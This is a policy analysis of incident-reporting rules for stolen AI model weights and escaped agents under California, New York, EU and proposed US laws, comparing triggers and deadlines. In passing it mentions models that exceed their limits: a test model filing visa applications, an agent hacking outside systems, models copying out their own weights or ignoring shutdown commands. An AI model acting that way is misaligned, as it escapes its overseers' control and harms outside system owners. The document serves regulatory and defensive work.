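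A developer's incident report to California can be very short. Under the reporting section (also available from Counsel Stack), the state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description of it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. No field is required for the attacker's route, the stolen files, or the technical traces that would help other developers search their own networks. CISA's proposed CIRCIA report would require much more. A developer that learns something new later "may" amend its California report but does not have to.

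The state can withhold these reports from public records requests. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the federal government, the legislature, the governor and other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. Starting in 2027, the emergency services office must produce a yearly report with anonymized figures. Civil penalties under SB 53 can reach $1 million, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2025).

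California's SB 1047, the stricter bill that the legislature passed and Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a shorter window of 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53's longer window matters less than its injury condition, though, because even with a 72-hour deadline its definition would miss a theft that injured no one.

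### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act requires AI developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a deadline that California dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, giving the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description.

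The New York legislature's original version, passed in June 2025, covered the theft, escape or inadvertent release of model weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amendments replaced much of that text with definitions modelled on California's, so California's injury condition probably applies in New York too. If so, New York would get reports faster than California, but only of the same few incidents.

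The start of the 72-hour reporting period may also have changed. Under the June 2025 version, it could start when a developer learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Hochul's office described the amended duty as 72 hours from "determining" that one occurred. Read literally, the later wording gives companies that investigate slowly more time to report.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it and other state measures with Congress's plans, and the sponsor of the main federal bill counts it among the state laws the bill would displace. A developer with business in Illinois needs to check the law's own definition and deadline, because a state can borrow from California's law and still set a different deadline, as New York did.

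### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

In the European Union, the reporting duty falls on companies that put general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the EU market, wherever the models were trained. The AI Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A theft from a data center in Virginia may therefore have to be reported to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, even if no NIS2 regulator has jurisdiction over the data center.

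Article 55 requires these developers to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents its machines remains responsible for that security and has to obtain the compute provider's help by contract.

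"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives its signatories these limits for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of the weights by a person or by the model itself
- ten days for a death
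- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting period generally starts when the developer becomes aware its model was involved. Signatories also commit to sending updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports cover the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, the developer's response and, once known, the root cause. This is much closer to what an investigator needs than California's short form.

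The code's five-day limit is the clearest existing commitment on stolen weights, but its legal basis is weaker than it appears. Signing the code is voluntary, and in 2025 Meta declined, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the deadlines. The Act itself defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and copying a file causes none of these directly. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that a theft without such results isn't a serious incident.

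The duty to report a theft is less clear when the model is still in training. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the market, and a half-trained checkpoint may be months from that. Signatories commit to managing risk over a model's whole life, which favours reporting the theft. A developer without that commitment could wait for a clearer answer from the AI Office.

### The White House demand

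President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate AI strategy. Its leaders soon had to respond to a case in which one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public State Department form in August, and another in May. None went through and the department's systems weren't compromised, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report.

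*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders told AI companies in mid-October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", inadequate correction or a failure to take responsibility. In a statement to Axios, the Force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News notes that the announcement included no way to check compliance and no sanction.

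The demand is too vague to serve as much of a reporting duty. It addresses all "SI companies", which could mean five developers or several hundred. It doesn't define what triggers the duty, so a company can't tell whether its time to report starts with a suspicious log entry or a finished investigation. "Delayed" presumably means anything short of immediate, but the demand sets no deadline. It would be hard to name a law that a developer had broken by waiting a week, though the delay might draw an angry response from the White House.

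Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, cited the visa case on 17 October as a reason to consider mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He also made a timely and comprehensive reporting process a central priority. This suggests that no binding process existed at the time.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the Force, got the job of building the system. Stan says it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and other problems. This would be far broader than SB 53, perhaps too broad. Users constantly find jailbreaks, and without a severity threshold the system would attract the flood of low-value reports that companies feared from CISA.

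The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day window, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Counting from that day, the window closes on 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but, Stan writes, did not discuss new laws or rules.

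By early December there was no public sign of a finished reporting system. Officials met six companies on 3 December to set dates under the White House accord, the voluntary pledge that AI executives had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists milestones for external auditors, board committees and internal controls, but none for incident reports. One milestone bears on outward breaches, since the companies are to announce by 31 December a process for controls meant to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. A company with such controls should notice an escaped agent sooner, but it has not promised to report the escape to anyone.

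Michael's system could become legally enforceable through California's SB 53. The law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rule, provided the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent and aims at catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and breaking that standard becomes a violation of state law. If the Force published written guidance that met these conditions and California designated it, the state could enforce the Force's requests against developers that had chosen to follow the guidance.

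### The FRONTIER Act

The broadest federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It copies California's four-part definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but omits the words about death and injury from the parts on weights and loss of control. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, would therefore be reportable even if it caused no death or injury.

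The bill also has no equivalent of CIRCIA's requirement that a loss be "substantial". If an engineer opened a weights file without permission and then closed it, the developer would have to report the incident. That might produce many trivial reports. But an investigator often can't tell in the first days whether someone who opened the files also copied them, and under a rule based on access, the developer doesn't have to decide that before reporting.

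Whether an outward breach must be reported depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. An agent that ignores a shutdown command would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the term covers an agent that is told to break into a practice server and breaks into a stranger's by mistake, while following its instructions as it understood them. Although the developer would have lost control of the exercise, it could argue that it still controlled the model.

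Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it had occurred, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This trigger is close to CIRCIA's. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours from discovery to tell a law enforcement agency. Other reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the rules and license auditors.

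The required content is nearly as limited as California's: the date, why the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use. But the Under Secretary could add to the list by regulation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so a developer that hid a theft for two months could in theory face up to about $60 million in penalties.

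Members of the public, including employees, could use the same confidential channel. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critical reading of the bill, points out that the bill omits the whistleblower protections in the draft it was based on. An engineer could be fired for reporting a theft that the company was hiding. This seems a serious gap, because reports from individuals matter most when the company conceals a theft.

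The 72-hour deadline was also a late addition. The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, gave developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Seven weeks later, the standard deadline had been cut to 72 hours.

The bill shares California's problem with unfinished models and makes it worse by requiring that a foundation model be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The phrase helps establish Congress's power to legislate, but a checkpoint from the middle of a training run is neither on sale nor in ordinary use. Drafters who want to protect training sites could fix this by explicitly including checkpoints in the definition.

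### Other federal bills

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another U.S. House bill, has a longer reporting window and covers a much wider list of events. Under the June text, written by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, a developer would have seven days to report after it knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred, and would have to report imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm sooner. The Secretary of Commerce would receive the reports, could shorten the seven-day window by rule, and would decide within 180 days of enactment which models and developers are covered.

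The bill goes further than the FRONTIER Act on weights. It covers attempted theft if the developer thinks the thief had a credible prospect of success, and signs that a model is trying to move its own weights out. A developer that stopped an intruder at the last firewall would probably have to report the attempt, which CIRCIA would not require. The bill also covers near misses that would have posed a serious risk and failed only by luck, such as when a thief found the weights but didn't recognise them.

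It also covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to obtain unauthorized access to systems. Behaviour that comes solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it is exempt if the model is not in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. In the hypothetical hacking exercise with an open route to the internet, the developer asked the agent to hack but not to leave the test network. The developer and the Secretary would therefore argue about whether the evaluation alone elicited the break-in.

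Reports would have to identify, as far as known, the suspected attacker, the method and weakness used, the safeguard that failed and any national security implications. Developers would also have to file supplementary reports. In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use it to regulate the developer, though the Secretary could still enforce the reporting duty. Penalties could reach $2 million, again counted daily.

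Developers have reason to fear that reporting their own failures within a week, before their lawyers know the facts, will provide material for a lawsuit. These protections address that fear, but the ban on regulatory use would also stop an agency from tightening a security rule for a company because of what that company had reported. The government could respond to the immediate danger but would need independent evidence to do more.

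The bill would give the Secretary 48 hours after receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk to inform party leaders and the chairs of certain committees in Congress. Some accounts of the bill mention this deadline, but it would not apply to the developer, who would report only to the Secretary.

S. 5601, a Senate bill for AI companies that supply the Pentagon, would require reports within 72 hours, as the existing defence contract clause does. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, as California does.

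The table shows how the main texts apply to the 3 March theft described earlier. An analyst establishes on 22 March that nobody ordered the transfer, and the company confirms the theft on 2 April. Nobody is hurt, and the example assumes that each text covers the checkpoint.

| Text | First report due | Recipient | Content | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | None | Office of Emergency Services | Date, reasons, short statement, internal use | In force |
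| New York: RAISE Act | Probably none | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Date, reasons, short description | Enacted; in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| EU: AI Act with code of practice | 27 March, or 7 April if awareness begins with confirmation | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Events, model, harm, response, cause | Act in force; five-day limit is a commitment of signatories |
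| US: FRONTIER Act | 25 March | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Date, reasons, internal use, anything added by rule | Bill |
| US: AI Incident Reporting Act | 29 March | Secretary of Commerce | Attacker, method, weakness, failed safeguard, security implications | Bill |

### After the November election

Neither House bill is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

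Then the Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January lapses, and its sponsor must reintroduce it. Moran is in a reasonable position to do so because he co-chairs a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, but he will be in the minority.

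The two sponsors' main difficulty is preemption, the power of a federal law to override state law. Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that, despite the word "new", the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as existing laws the bill would displace.

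Industry groups want one national rule. Without one, a developer that trains in several states would have to compare definitions and deadlines during a crisis, which is a real burden. The trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, so it is almost no use for estimating the cost of filing a second incident report.

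In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the earlier draft's three-year freeze on state laws. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill had a 15-day reporting window. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how that bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". States have so far written the only AI incident laws in the country, and their lawmakers have some reason to doubt that Congress would replace those laws promptly.

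For stolen weights, though, the federal bill is stricter than the California law it would displace, because it covers quiet thefts that the state law misses. But the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting channel, and if state duties lapsed before it opened, developers might have no duty to report to anyone for some months.

Trahan's November summary replaces the ban with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Which state provisions survived would depend largely on whether courts compared whole laws or single clauses. SB 53's reporting clause looks weaker than the federal one because it has a longer window and an injury condition, so courts comparing single clauses would probably find it preempted. New York's 72-hour window would match the federal one, but its definition might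 still fall short. A drafter could avoid years of litigation by listing which state clauses stay.

### A proposal that covered computing clusters

All of these texts, passed or pending, place the duty on developers. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would also have applied directly to the owners of computing hardware. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and from companies that acquired, developed or possessed very large computing clusters. A cluster qualified if its network ran faster than 300 gigabits per second and its theoretical peak exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second. At that peak it could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

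The reports would have described planned training, the ownership of model weights and the measures protecting them. They would have been due periodically, and a theft would not have triggered a 72-hour reporting deadline. Even so, the government would have known which sites to warn when it learned of an attack on one of them.

The proposal relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industry. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule.

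### Who has to report now

As of December 2026, the AI-specific reporting duties in force apply only to developers. Under SB 53, frontier developers must report incidents that have killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, as well as certain kinds of deception by their models. In the EU, they must report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, and developers that signed the code have also promised to report stolen weights within five days. New York will add its own duty on 1 January. The Super Intelligence Force's demand puts political pressure on developers, but nothing published so far makes it a legal deadline.

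A compute provider has no reporting duties under these AI laws unless it also trains a model. Its duties come from general laws, such as NIS2 in the EU and, once the final rule takes effect, CIRCIA in the United States. At a shared site in California, the provider may be the first to notice a large transfer at night, but SB 53 doesn't require it to tell the developer, and the developer's 15-day reporting period doesn't start until the developer discovers the incident. Only their contract can require the provider to notify the developer.

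No AI-specific American law now in force requires anyone to report a theft of model weights that has harmed no one, or a failed attempt, even one that nearly succeeded. None of the AI laws in force requires a developer to tell the owner of an outside system that the developer's agent has broken into it. The reports go to governments, which may or may not warn the owner.

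## Choosing what starts the clock and how long it runs

Anyone drafting a reporting rule for training sites can borrow from many existing rules, but their deadlines vary widely. The federal council's September 2023 review found US deadlines from one hour to 60 days, and some rules that said only "promptly" or "without delay", according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*. Part of this range reflects the rules' different purposes. Agencies concerned with national or economic security typically want a report within hours or days, while consumer and privacy rules allow between a week and two months, as Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) explains. A drafter should therefore decide what the recipient will do with a report before setting the deadline.

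### Four possible triggers

In the earlier example, an intruder copies a checkpoint on 3 March, an analyst notices the transfer on 20 March, and by 22 March she has established that nobody ordered it. The company confirms the theft on 2 April. Suppose its executives decide on 9 April that the loss is material to investors. A 72-hour deadline could then fall on any of four days, depending on which event starts the clock, and the first and last of those days are more than five weeks apart.

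| Trigger | Clock starts | 72 hours end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 3 March | 6 March | The deadline can pass before anyone knows of the theft |
| Discovery | 20 March | 23 March | "Discovery" could mean the first odd signal or the confirmed theft |
| Reasonable belief | 22 March | 25 March | Outsiders can't easily tell when the belief became reasonable |
| Determination of materiality | 9 April | 12 April | The company controls the starting date |

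The time of the theft is the easiest trigger to define but the hardest to comply with, because the deadline can pass before the company knows about the theft. This trigger gives companies a reason to detect thefts quickly, but a separate duty to monitor the weights would do that without making them unknowingly break the law. The report should still include the date of the theft, because it shows how long the intruder went unnoticed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) mentions a simple way to handle uncertain dates, which is to have the reporter mark each one as known, estimated or unknown.

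A rule that starts the clock at discovery must define discovery. If it means the first alert, the clock will start every day at a large site, because automated monitoring produces many alerts that staff then have to sort. If it means confirmation, the deadline in the example moves to 5 April. The definition should also cover reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, not thefts, but a quiet theft seems at least as likely to be reported by a person, such as a technician who notices something odd or an outsider who emails the company.

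At a shared site, the rule must also specify whether the compute provider's discovery of a breach counts as the developer's. Counting it would be harsh on the developer unless the provider has to tell the developer promptly. Fein and colleagues advise companies to require this in their contracts with vendors.

The reasonable belief standard in the proposed CIRCIA rule of April 2024 permits a brief preliminary assessment by experts before the 72 hours begin, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. In the example, that assessment took only two days because the analyst worked fast. Had she gone on holiday on 21 March, the company could have argued that it had no reasonable belief until she came back.

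A drafter could close that gap with a backstop, for example by starting the clock once an outbound transfer from the weight storage has gone unexplained for 48 hours. In both cases, the clock would then start on 22 March. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a much broader trigger in guidance for South Korea's financial sector, which requires a report to the supervisor when there is a concern that an incident may occur. At a training site under constant attack, that trigger would require constant reporting.

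A materiality trigger suits investors, but it works much less well for an agency that wants to catch a thief, because executives have to estimate the damage before the clock starts.

A trigger can also require a developer to establish too many facts before reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise the state laws in California, New York and Illinois for this in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI. Before reporting a model's deception, a developer has to decide that the behaviour meets every part of the legal definition. Often nobody can tell without an investigation, which the report was supposed to prompt.

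One way around this is to make the judgement beforehand. In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model poses no threat to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would then be a reportable incident. Ortega admits that this gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that an agency might review each case and insist on certain claims.

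His proposal covers publicly released models, but the method would also suit a training site. Suppose a developer has claimed that no single administrator can move weights out of the storage zone. If one administrator does so, even by accident, the claim is false and the clock starts, whether or not the developer knows who did it or why.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A deadline can help to stop a theft only if the report arrives before the copy is complete. Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and assume that each takes up two bytes:

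10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 × 10¹² bits

Dividing by the speed of the link gives the copying time:

- at 100 megabits per second, 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours
- at 1 gigabit per second, 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours
- at 10 gigabits per second, 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

These figures assume that the thief can use the link's full bandwidth without interruption. The same model stored at one byte per parameter would take half as long to transfer.

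Running the same calculation backwards gives the transfer speed above which the copy is complete before the deadline. The last column of the table below lists this speed, generously assuming that the company notices the theft at the first byte and uses all the time it has. The middle columns are rough estimates for a competent developer with decent logs.

| Window | What the reporter probably knows | What a government could still do | Copy is complete if the link is faster than |
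|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | An alarm, the machine involved, perhaps the receiving address | Ask the receiving server's host to freeze it | 4.4 gigabits per second |
| 24 hours | Which account moved the files, roughly how much, and that nobody ordered it | Warn other sites; ask outside companies to keep their records | 185 megabits per second |
| 72 hours | A likely way in, the files involved, perhaps whether the intruder is still inside | Give other sites specific traces to search for | 62 megabits per second |
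| 15 days | A fuller timeline and probably a cause | Investigate, prepare for misuse, change the rules | 12 megabits per second |

Fast links are standard in data centres, so a 72-hour report will almost always describe a completed theft. Even a one-hour deadline is too late at 10 gigabits per second. The assumption about the first byte also makes every row look better than it would in practice. In the March example, the analyst noticed the transfer 17 days after it happened.

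The site's own equipment therefore has to stop the copying. Thiergart and colleagues recommend a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, which would help far more than any deadline. At 10 megabits per second, copying the two terabytes would take more than 18 days, long enough for a person to notice and disconnect the equipment.

### What a notice is for once a copy exists

In its advice on CIRCIA, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024) describes how the government can use incident reports to warn similar organisations, direct a response, and learn how much harm incidents do. These uses don't depend on stopping the attack in progress.

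When weights are stolen, the most useful thing a report does is probably to help warn other sites. Someone who got into one training site through a flaw in its job scheduler may try the same flaw at the next. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told MeriTalk that the agency uses reports to identify new campaigns and warn potential targets. A warning after one day might arrive before the second break-in, but after 15 days the intruder has had two weeks to try other sites.

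Speed also matters if the stolen files haven't spread. A thief may leave them on one rented server for a few days while looking for hardware to run them on. With luck, police could learn the server's address in time to ask the hosting company to freeze it, but they could never be sure it held the only copy. The company's connection records may also be useful, but it may routinely delete them after a set period.

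Once the thief has made several copies, notice mainly helps people prepare for misuse. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the government can press operators of important systems to fix flaws in their software sooner. These fixes take weeks or months, so a few days' delay in the first report matters less.

The other kinds of breach differ in how quickly they need to be reported. An agent that has broken out of a test network may still be attacking other machines when its developer finds out, so a report within an hour could prevent damage, especially if it also goes to the owners of those machines. A three-day delay in reporting a sabotaged training run rarely matters unless the company is about to release the model.

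### The case for 24 hours and the case for slower reports

In a March 2025 research paper, which has no legal force, Ortega proposed that developers notify a government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and within 24 hours at the latest. A developer would call a 24-hour telephone line or send a standard form to a monitored address. The form would ask for a brief account of what led to the incident, its effects, and the developer's response. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response and, once the immediate danger was over, demand access to the model and the records to find the cause. It could also require all relevant developers to improve their security.

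He accepts that a developer will understand little about an event after a day, and may need part of that day to decide whether it is reportable. He thinks the agency's need to contain some incidents quickly outweighs these drawbacks.

Most of his supporting examples come from other dangerous industries in the United States. A nuclear plant has between one and 24 hours to notify its regulator, depending on severity. A laboratory has 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, and an aircraft operator must report an accident immediately. These duties apply even if nobody has fallen ill or died. In 2024, for example, a nuclear utility reported that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

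These precedents show that companies can work under such deadlines and that a first report can be short. They are weaker evidence that AI developers should have the same 24-hour deadline. A plant operator can see from an instrument that a safety system has failed, but an analyst may need a day to find out that a large transfer was a routine backup.

Ortega also gives examples of how fast governments have acted. US authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, and officials evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl after 36 hours. At Three Mile Island, the governor announced a partial evacuation after about 56 hours. In each case the government could land planes or move people, but it has no comparable way to call back a stolen file. The World Trade Center attack was also visible to everyone, whereas a theft of weights may be known only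 to the developer. This makes a duty to report more necessary, but does little to help choose the right number of hours.

Arnold and Llerena's July 2026 advice on timing can be read as an answer to Ortega's proposal, though they don't discuss it. They think only a small subset of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response from law enforcement and others. The law could set slower deadlines for many other events so that engineers can concentrate on fixing the problem. If a fast report would interfere with that work, they would require a simple notice that an incident has happened, then a fuller report after the event is over or when officials ask for it. They find periodic reports attractive for less urgent information.

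Since Ortega's first report is also short, the disagreement is mainly about which events should be reported quickly. Arnold and Llerena want model theft and loss of control reported even if nobody has been harmed. They don't say how fast, but they count events like the Hugging Face breach among those that could wait. That is defensible for a report to a government once the developer has shut the agents down. It would be a poor rule for telling the victim, who is meanwhile trying to work out who broke in. Arnold and Llerena also want to know how quickly OpenAI alerted the companies affected by that breach.

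The content of the first report probably matters more than its exact deadline. The European Commission has proposed giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report breaches of personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The EU's data protection bodies supported the extension because it would reduce administrative work, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. A commentator quoted by the law firm White & Case (2026) welcomed the extra day but expected it to make "very little difference for most companies", since first reports are necessarily high-level. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits the table above, where the large differences are between one day and fifteen.

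CISA seems to lean the same way. When participants at its June 2026 meetings objected to the 72-hour limit, CISA pointed them to the later updates that CIRCIA allows. Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that the agency will keep the limit and may ask for less detail.

For a training site, a sensible rule would require a brief notice within 24 hours of a reasonable belief that someone has taken model weights or that an agent has escaped into outside systems. The notice needs little more than the model involved, when staff discovered the incident, whether the intruder or agent is still active, and a phone number that someone will answer at night. A fuller report could follow after 72 hours or a week. Other events, such as an escape that the developer contained within its own network, could wait for the fuller report.

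Even a bare notice needs some structure. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. They describe the European Commission's template, in which the initial report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definite cause.

### How serious an event must be

A short deadline has no effect if the definition of a reportable incident excludes the event. California's law requires a report of stolen weights only after someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, still a House bill in early December 2026, would require a report for unauthorized access alone.

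*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify reporting before any harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The third condition fits stolen weights especially well. The developer knows about the theft, but a hospital attacked with the model six months later won't know where the attacker's tools came from. Whether the second condition is met depends on how capable the model is.

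Public health already works this way for a few diseases. World Health Organization rules require countries to report any case of smallpox or SARS, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues put the exfiltration of weights on a similar list for AI, along with a model's help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and a developer's loss of control. They tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for neither. None involved stolen weights, so that part of their scheme remains untested. The scheme also concerns when to involve other countries, which calls for a higher threshold than a company's report to its own government.

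The objection to requiring reports of access alone is that minor reports will bury the serious ones, which is what companies fear from CIRCIA. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a related fear that sweeping duties would burden AI developers without producing much useful information. He prefers a focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Sidhu and colleagues add that reports also burden the recipient, particularly if people have to read each one. They also give the counterargument that small incidents, viewed together, can reveal a serious problem.

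The worry about receiving too many reports to read is much more convincing for CIRCIA than for a rule about model weights. About 316,000 organisations would have to comply with the proposed CIRCIA rule, according to an estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). If each reported one incident a year, CISA would receive 316,000 reports. Few companies train models large enough for the frontier laws to apply. If there were twenty, and each reported one trivial access every week, the total would be 1,040 reports a year, which a small office could read.

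Still, operators need not treat every access as an emergency. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which applies to financial firms, instead sets measurable thresholds for serious incidents. Gomez and colleagues list several, including an impact on more than 10% of users, a duration of over 24 hours, and a cost above €100,000. The Act also makes firms add together related incidents with the same root cause, so a series of small failures can count as one large incident.

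Those numbers would miss a theft of weights, which may affect no users and interrupt nothing. A drafter could instead make the notice requirement depend on whether the person with unauthorized access also had a way to move the files out. If an engineer opens the wrong folder on a machine with no outside connection, the developer would note it in a quarterly list. If someone uses a technician's stolen password on a storage server that can reach the internet, the developer would have to give notice within a day, even without proof that anything left. Several odd logins with the same password would count as one incident.

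There is little data on how these rules work in practice, including how many reports existing regimes receive, how many arrive late or never, and how many early reports turn out to be wrong. Fein and colleagues record companies' predictions about CIRCIA, whose mandatory duties haven't started and so have produced no reports to count. Bloomberg Government mentions a rise of almost 50% in AI incidents in an OECD database between April and October 2025. That database relies on media reports, so it can't include thefts that nobody has disclosed, and the rise may partly reflect wider coverage. European data protection authorities have received breach notices under a 72-hour limit since 2018, and their files would be a good place to look before anyone relies on the companies' predictions.

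### What makes a company candid

A company that discovers a theft usually knows more about it than anyone else, and at first it may be the only one that knows. Whether it tells the authorities everything depends partly on what they and others can do with the information.

Confidentiality is the easiest condition to provide. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a voluntary US reporting system, recommends forms that allow a lot of information but require very little. Contributors could stay anonymous to everyone except the system's staff, and those who agreed to share a redacted account would get better access to other companies' reports. That access is useful for training sites because it gives a developer something in return for sharing. But a redacted report about a theft from one of the few companies that train frontier models may still be easy to trace.

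Croxton and colleagues would also separate the recipient of reports from the regulator. Their example is aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that aviation reporting in the United States also includes limited immunity from enforcement, to encourage voluntary reports of safety problems. This arrangement is harder to copy for stolen weights, because a pilot who reports his own mistake needs reassurance more than help, while a developer may need the police within hours. The recipient therefore has to be able to pass the report on.

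Companies, or at least their lawyers, worry more about liability than about publicity. Thierer thinks reporting could invite lawsuits. In the same article, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that supports a national incident database, replies that a company with a record of reporting and fixing problems can show a court that it acted reasonably. Her argument works for a company that has behaved well, but it gives little reassurance to one whose first report has to admit that it left a storage server open to the internet.

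The AI Incident Reporting Act, which is still a House bill, would help such a company more by keeping its report out of court. That protection is easiest to justify for the early notice, because the company writes it when it knows least and is most likely to be wrong.

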